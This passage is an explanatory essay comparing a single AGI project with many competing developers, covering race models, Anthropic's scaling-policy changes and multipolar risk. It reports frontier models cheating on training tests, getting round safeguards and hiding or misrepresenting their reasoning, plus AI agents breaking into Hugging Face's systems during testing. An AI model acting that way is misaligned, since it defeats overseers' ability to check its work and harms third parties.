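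*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also invites applications for grants from the non-profit Foresight Institute, describes further dangers of a single centre of control. Whoever ran it could permanently entrench their own values. The top job would attract ruthless people, and attackers would have one obvious target. Other nuclear powers might strike first if they thought a takeover was coming. A single organisation would also do less *red-teaming* (deliberately searching for ways to make a system misbehave) than a whole industry and its users, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed.

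The essay concedes that a world of many AI developers has serious dangers of its own. More people could engineer pathogens or launch cyberattacks, someone might always be attempting a takeover, and competitors can get stuck in situations they would all like to leave. Its remedies are mostly technical. One is to build software from isolated parts, each with access only to what it needs, so that a single breach does not expose the rest. The seL4 microkernel, a small core for operating systems, works this way. Its designers proved its isolation mathematically, and autonomous systems running on it withstood attacks in a test by the Pentagon's research agency. Another remedy is to have personal AI assistants find, negotiate and check agreements between people who would otherwise not trust each other. Much of this is still at an early stage, and the essay says that some of the encryption it would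 use cannot yet run at the scale of large AI systems.

Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against a single AGI project, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. A developer has good reason to expose a flaw in a competitor's model, but much less reason to expose a shortcut it also takes.

### An ecosystem of firms

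*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) is a reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development inside one American company. In the scenario, the company's executives make nearly all the important decisions, and only the White House can stop them. The reply points out that such a company would need investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers throughout, and that they would learn what it was doing and could influence it. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, for example, depended on support from Microsoft.

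The company would also need customers. In the scenario, it charges $20,000 a month for an AI researcher while its rivals are less than a year behind. According to the reply, competition would push such prices down sharply. To earn more, the company would have to work with many other firms that fit AI into particular businesses. Serving those firms would take up chips it could otherwise use to improve its own models, which would slow an intelligence explosion.

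Events since then support part of this. Anthropic had to publish its voting structure to sell shares, but its public shareholders gained information without much power. Investors who do have power may want faster releases to recoup their investment.

A government may still be able to seize control of advanced AI even if its developers depend on many other firms. The Commerce Department got Anthropic's best models switched off in under five hours with one letter. If a developer relies on a few cloud companies and one chip manufacturer, a government can put pressure on those companies too. The ecosystem essay welcomes this as a way for policymakers to steer developers away from letting AI improve itself. It also accepts that the economic constraints would increasingly break down after superintelligence. A commenter doubts that they will hold even until then, because groups of existing AI systems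 might find a route to superintelligence that doesn't need ever larger data centres.

The argument also has a technical version. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes a possible AGI made of many cooperating agents instead of one system. It cites AlphaStar, a set of interacting agents that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at expert level, but says such examples lack the agency that general intelligence requires. Such a design would spread control only if different people owned the agents, whereas DeepMind owned all the agents in AlphaStar.

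### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They define centralising as merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader, which excludes rules that make many developers seek permission. They use "Western" to mean more or less "American", because they expect no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. They also debated their conclusions with readers in the comments on a forum copy, *Should there be just one western AGI project*.

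Merging the projects would reduce racing inside the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project might still race each other, and regulation could limit racing between separate companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety if developers scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with safer products. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether these benefits outweigh the temptation to cut corners that competition creates. Formal models of racing also address this question.

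Davidson has since become more worried. A reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the reader, used them anyway because they were capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for consumer pressure, though he doubted that a typical government project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. His later view suggests that merging some of the five frontier developers in the United States might help.

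It is unclear whether merging American developers into one project would increase or reduce racing with China. A faster American project might reduce it, because a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. Suppose American developers would reach AGI six months before China. They could spend at most six months on safety before China caught up. If a merged project reached AGI six months sooner and China kept to its old pace, the project would have up to a year.

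A merged project might gain this time by pooling chips. The five American developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. At the pace MIRI assumes, a training run 3.5 times as large is equivalent to slightly more than a year of progress. The gain would come only once, and the project could lose some of it to bureaucracy or to a narrower range of ideas.

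Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising American AI development would make racing with China worse. They suggest that China could speed up by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal American models, or could blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A US government that had centralised to beat China might also be less willing to pause, however large its lead. A longer lead calms a race only if the people in charge know how far ahead they are and act rationally on it.

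A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even be more exposed than several small ones, as in Hadshar's example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. She expects that the government could protect between two and five projects to the second-highest level on RAND's five-level scale for securing model weights, and perhaps to the highest.

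One commenter illustrated the risk of theft with invented numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of success against a single project, but only a 33% chance against each of three because they must divide their efforts, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Each of the three projects would have to cut its risk to about 21% for their combined risk to match the single project's. This assumes the attempts are independent. A weakness shared by all three projects would lower the combined figure.

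Another reader objected that the comparison should hold the model's abilities fixed, because an equally capable model should tempt the same thieves whoever built it, and a national project would guard it better. The authors replied that the merger itself would show China that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. They concluded that centralising is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

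Hadshar and Davidson also expect centralising to concentrate power, though they are unsure by how much. A single project would command more resources than any company does now, and no rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It could more easily give its models *secret loyalties*, hidden biases towards the interests of the people who control them. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since the president has limited attention and could work more closely with one project than with several.

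Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, many companies might adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law might forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a company with rivals may lose customers to them if it refuses to sell its best model, while a monopoly that wants to refuse only has to get the policy changed. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

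They conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress how uncertain this is and warn readers against being confident that centralising would be good. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on a fairly low estimate of the danger from misalignment, below 10%. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still want one project, provided that it reduced racing.

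### More chances of a disaster

The strongest reply in the comments compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems, with each project adding a draw. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of producing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 23%. The commenter thinks a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could undo, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. If so, it would be better to build AGIs rarely, inspect each one closely, and use any aligned system to improve the odds before building another.

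Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned system is less dangerous if powerful aligned ones also exist. Davidson argued that one responsible company might solve alignment and share the solution, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, and that either would change how everyone else behaved. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

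The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson accepted that his argument might fail later. He thought that, at the time and for the next few years, one good developer could do more good than one bad developer could do harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons that might end the world.

The urn makes projects look more independent than they are. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all of them at once. Five such projects would therefore be less than five times as risky as one, but Hadshar's reply would also be weaker, because five similar attempts at alignment are not much better than one.

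John Wentworth, another commenter, thought the analysis had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralising would probably slow AI progress a great deal. He cited fusion power, arguing that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another reader thought fusion progressed slowly because it needed better magnets, materials and electronics. A third noted that many of today's fusion start-ups use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, which suggests that central funding had neglected them.

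Thierer also rejects central control because he expects it to slow innovation, though anyone who wants more time for alignment research would see that as an advantage. The authors accepted this view as reasonable, but disliked relying on bureaucracy for the delay because it would also make safety work slower and less competent.

### Light regulation or licensed developers

Thierer rejects both licensing and public ownership, but would accept broad taxes and rules that apply to businesses generally. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise argue that AI policy shouldn't presume that a new technology needs new government controls. They credit America's light-touch approach with letting consumers and innovators find the best uses of earlier technologies.

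Hadshar and Davidson would accept far more intervention to keep several developers in business. They suggest that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. To stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell cheap access to models close to its best. The government could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. Thierer would surely call this central control. The commenter with the urn did call it that, and approved of it. Davidson replied that a regulator that can refuse permission is still very different from a single project that is the only one with the technology.

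Hadshar and Davidson also mention a hybrid in which one project would do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests, and private companies would adapt its models and sell them. A longer version in the comments calls for more than five such companies. The hybrid would end the Western race to train larger models, while companies would still compete for customers. But the central project would hold the weights of every frontier model in the West, so the design depends on whether anyone could prevent it from using them for other purposes.

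In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to companies that investors from around the world can own. The host government could block products and halt training, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. Foreign investors, including those from rival states, would have something to lose from a conflict over AGI. Bostrom argues this would also be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people.

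He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. If Americans owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 0.96. The gap is small, and it reflects the distribution of profits more than the distribution of power. Bostrom's example allows founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so a few people could still control a widely owned company.

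Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were several, one that refused to sell something harmful might lose the business to a competitor, so anyone who wants the leading developer to be able to act on its conscience should want very few. He also expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to meet with the developer constantly or work inside it, which would be easier to arrange with one company than with five.

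## Does competition make developers less careful?

A developer that takes extra care loses time and customers, while everyone benefits if it avoids a disaster. With a rival close behind, it may take less care than it would alone. Advocates of a halt, of an international project and of a national project all rely on some version of this argument. Three researchers modelled it mathematically in 2013, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence of how developers behave under pressure.

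### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

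Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If the strongest possible team takes every precaution and the weakest takes none, the weakest catches up completely when µ is 1 but closes only a tenth of the gap when µ is 10.

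Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, *e* at 1 and µ at 2, the result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Both take full precautions, and one considers lowering its safety level by 0.1. That would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a tenth of those wins would now end in disaster, a loss of five points that cancels the gain. Both teams therefore keep taking full precautions. If µ were 1, the same cut would raise the chance of winning by about ten points, and both teams would keep lowering their safety levels until the risk of disaster reached 50%.

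If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A team with a capability of 0.5 takes few precautions because it would probably lose if it were careful, while a team with the maximum of 2 takes every precaution. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages 4/3. The winner's average safety level is therefore 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

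If both teams know everything, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. The other team would have to drop every precaution just to catch up, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster. If the leader took more care, its rival could win by taking less. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

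### More teams, more hostility, more knowledge

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely the best one is to be weak. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

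More hostility never makes the race safer. Surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing their own makes the race more dangerous, and knowing their rivals' as well usually adds to the danger, though this extra knowledge can make the race safer when hostility and µ are both low. Openness may therefore fail to calm a race, since an inspector who tells each side how close the other is might encourage both to hurry. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

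They recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where risk-taking brings little advantage.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several ways their model simplifies reality. Real teams have only a rough idea of each other's abilities, are more hostile to some rivals than to others, and adjust their precautions over time. Another assumption matters more for the choice between one developer and many. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, so a single developer with no rivals would face no danger. People who think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence will reject this assumption. If they are right, merging all the teams would give researchers more time but would not by itself make the AI safe.

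The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage. It has no customers who prefer a reliable product, no regulator, and no way for one team to use another's safety research. In the model, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas real developers often disagree about that. The model is therefore more useful for showing what to look for, especially whether a developer becomes less careful as its lead shrinks, and its percentages are not forecasts.

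### Racing between countries

Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the United States and China in their October 2026 paper. They define AGI slightly more weakly, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They argue that a country that races risks losing the race, starting a war, or losing control of its own AI.

At most one country can win an AI race, and it might not be the United States. A race would also add to the danger of war, partly by pushing armed forces to automate, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Officials can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so it would be hard to tell who was ahead, and both sides might go to war expecting to win.

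Losing control of AI is the danger that has no precedent in earlier arms races. A race leaves less time and money for alignment research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint work between the two countries harder. Officials might accept a substantial risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was worse. Within a country, a government can at least stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, but no regulator has authority over two rival states. And when many actors judge the same danger separately, the one that most underestimates it goes ahead first. Rendall and colleagues see some hope, because one country that solves alignment can share the solution with all the others.

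The paper argues that China has not been racing, citing the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has not been consistent either, having loosened its limits on chip sales to China several times. The paper mostly argues from incentives and cites the 2013 model in support, so the two papers are not independent evidence that competition erodes safety.

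### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most direct evidence about a developer comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that contains no unconditional commitment to pause.

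Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, in line with the race model, that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry ought to do. It says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME magazine that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

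Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its post on the change. It said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company also complained that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that some safeguards were beyond any single company, citing RAND's view that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

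The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a less careful rival is close behind, which is the case that worries most people. In this respect Anthropic resembles the leader in the race model, whose precautions depend on its lead. A revision in April made clear that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but does not require it to (Anthropic, 2026).

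Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. The company also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The episode shows that the prospect of competition can weaken a promise, but not that any particular model was less safe as a result.

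### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges of the Center's own: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

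The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, so the warning evidently did not deter investors.

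A group this mixed can't all have signed for the same reason, and some of them presumably don't think racing is the problem. The statement is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic is more or less careful than its competitors. Axios reported on a safety scorecard that rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far above xAI, Meta and two Chinese developers. Even if Anthropic is more careful than most of its rivals, competition could easily make it less careful than it would otherwise be.

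Companies in the same race differ widely on the scorecard, which suggests that competition is not the only thing that determines how careful they are. But the scores also fit the version of the model in which each team knows only its own capability, because weaker teams take more risks in that version. Differences in management could explain the scores equally well.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

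On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Its more than two dozen sources, who were familiar with debates inside the companies, described these models as difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

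They gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning models write out before acting, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

Some sources think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

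The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, other insiders have said similar things under their own names. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Another insider, Marks, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

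This testimony helps answer the question because it describes developers' motives, but it may be unreliable, since a company that would have gone ahead anyway can use its rivals as an excuse.

### Evidence of restraint

Competition has sometimes spread good practice, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built filters against bioweapons requests that resembled Anthropic's. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such policies. Anthropic's current policy also commits it to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost. However, these measures are mostly cheap, and Anthropic says that it could afford its present safeguards alone but might not be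 able to afford those that stronger models need.

Companies have also held models back. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at the time and had strong commercial reasons to hurry, so the delay is evidence against the idea that no company will slow down alone. But the delay was short, and by 1 September OpenAI was planning a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

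A visible accident seems to have influenced AI companies more than any policy. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that the break-in changed how AI companies thought about making models more powerful (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Keeping a model off the market is also weaker evidence of care than it looks, because the developer can still use the model to get ahead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic did not plan to release but used heavily for its own coding and data generation. Unreleased models also caused some of the year's worst incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

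Customers reward some kinds of safety. They want systems that don't lose their data or invent facts, and a company that sells to banks or hospitals has good reason to provide them. But customers also dislike refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos partly because people complained about cost and too many refusals. No customer has much reason to pay extra to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

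One company's refusal may also achieve little if another takes the work. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

Overall, competition seems to allow safeguards that are cheap or that customers value, as well as short delays after a scare. It discourages much more strongly the costly, open-ended pauses that would matter most if a model turned out to be misaligned.

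### Would one project stop racing?

A single American project would remove the commercial rivalry but not the rivalry with China. In the race model with µ at 2, if five American developers and one Chinese developer all know each other's capabilities and hostility is 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 50%. Merging the five American developers lowers it to 23% if nothing else changes. But if the merger convinces both governments that they are in a struggle for dominance, and hostility rises to 1, the risk is 42% and most of the benefit disappears.

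This calculation leaves out the longer lead that a merged project might gain by pooling its chips, which could make the project safer. Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising would still worsen the race with China.

A worldwide monopoly would have no foreign rival, but its leaders might still not slow down. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued, though the war with Japan gave the project's leaders another reason to finish. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

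Competition can also arise inside a monopoly. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with the one at Los Alamos. Teams in a single AGI project would probably also compete for chips, promotion and credit. Their director could order all of them to stop, which no one can do to separate companies, but only if the director were willing to give that order.

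### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from developers' own records. If the time and computing power they devote to safety testing regularly fell after a rival's release, competition would be the likely cause. If those amounts stayed the same, the race model would look less relevant. Outsiders can rarely see such figures, though a regulator could demand them.

Anthropic's policy may produce some evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful. If the company finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its rivals pose a similar danger, it must explain in its published risk report how that comparison affected the decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. If Anthropic repeatedly used this justification, that would show that competition was influencing its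 decisions. A failure to slow down as promised after gaining a clear lead would be just as informative, because Anthropic could no longer blame its competitors.

An agreement between the companies would be a more direct test. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits in November based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). If every leading developer accepted such limits and then tested its models for longer, that would be strong evidence that rivalry had been making them less careful. If they signed and carried on as before, the cause of their lack of care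 would more likely be money, ambition or a sincere belief that the danger is small, all of which could also affect a single project.

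## Can the world stay safe if many actors hold powerful AI?

If developers resisted the pressure to cut safety and built only AI systems that did what their users wanted, some users might still want to cause mass destruction. Even if none did, competing companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back. People who want fewer actors to control AGI cite both dangers, while people who want many developers usually answer that the world can build defences.

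### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, who later proposed leaving AGI to widely owned companies, set out the danger of misuse in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this has been luck, because governments haven't been especially careful, and he notes that nobody can put a ball back.

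His main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and police could never collect all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities.

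Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

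He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance that binds states |
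| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than forecast | Rules that every country enforces |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

AI could fit any of these rows. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence under type 2a, because the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. But the usual worry about many actors having powerful AI is type 1.

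Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. If a weapon needs just one of them to devastate the world, 4,000 such people are about as dangerous as 8,000. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

The damage each attack does matters more than the number of attacks. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. AI that makes it easier to break into computer networks is therefore a smaller threat than AI that makes it equally easy to engineer pandemics, even if the network attacks are far more frequent.

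### Surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom concludes that general protection against type-1 vulnerabilities would require extremely effective policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and pass suspicious ones to officials, who could send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because an attacker could work from any that refused. Strong global governance or, in principle, a single dominant superpower could secure that cooperation.

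Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build such a surveillance system, and says he hasn't weighed all the arguments for and against it. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. If followers of a bad ideology took over a world government, they might permanently prevent political change. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to activate. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before the system runs, but is unsure whether these would work.

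*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that some technologies would by default destroy the civilization that invents them, but still rejects worldwide surveillance. It argues that states have built most of the weapons capable of mass destruction so far, and that a surveillance system run by states would be least able to restrain states themselves.

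Bostrom would start with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer laboratories needed their own machines. A company that sells access to an AI model but keeps the weights private can similarly watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Publishing the weights gives up that control, much as selling the DNA machines would. This kind of control requires far less surveillance than a panopticon, and it is compatible with several competing developers.

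### Harm without a villain

The second danger would remain even if malicious people had no access to AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a world with many AI systems could go badly without any of them rebelling.

Imagine two competing retailers whose AI systems do exactly what their managers ask. One lets its system order stock and set prices without waiting for approval. That retailer reacts in minutes, cuts its costs and takes customers from the other, which soon does the same. Their suppliers automate to keep up. The managers still have the authority to overrule the AI, but they no longer understand its decisions well enough to question them, and any firm that slows down for human review loses business.

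In Critch's version, automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and gradually use up things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Making each AI obedient to its owner does not solve this, because the harm comes from how the companies interact. The companies' owners would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to culture and government. Employers have needed workers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so even people without a vote have had some bargaining power. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars, institutions have less reason to serve people. A loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, for instance when automated companies use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues think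 people could lose influence in this way without any single transformative advance in AI.

The risk that companies will remove human approval to save money resembles Bostrom's type 2b vulnerability, in which many small choices add up to a disaster. He suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the population into a harmful act. A company that could save much more than that by removing human approval would be more tempted, and might think the removal harmless.

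*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one bleak economic path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Because no single system causes this, much of the paper's proposed remedy concerns how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs, rather than the models themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because mass unemployment might provoke a political backlash, or shrink the consumer spending that pays for new data centres, long before people had lost the ability to respond.

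Delegation is also reversible at first. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may hand decisions to AI while keeping the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how all of these would stop working. The retailer example shows how managers lose control of one company, but not why a parliament could not order every retailer to restore human approval at the same time.

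A single AGI project would not necessarily help, because retailers, banks and armies would still compete with one another even if they all rented the same model. A national or global authority would still have to regulate how people use AI, and a government could do that with five developers too. But rules in only one country could put its companies and armed forces at a disadvantage against those of other countries, so Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination.

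### How far open-weight models trail

The evidence from 2026 is more informative about misuse. After a dangerous ability first appears in a product, defenders have roughly as long to prepare as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. After that, anyone with enough chips can run a model with that ability and remove its safeguards.

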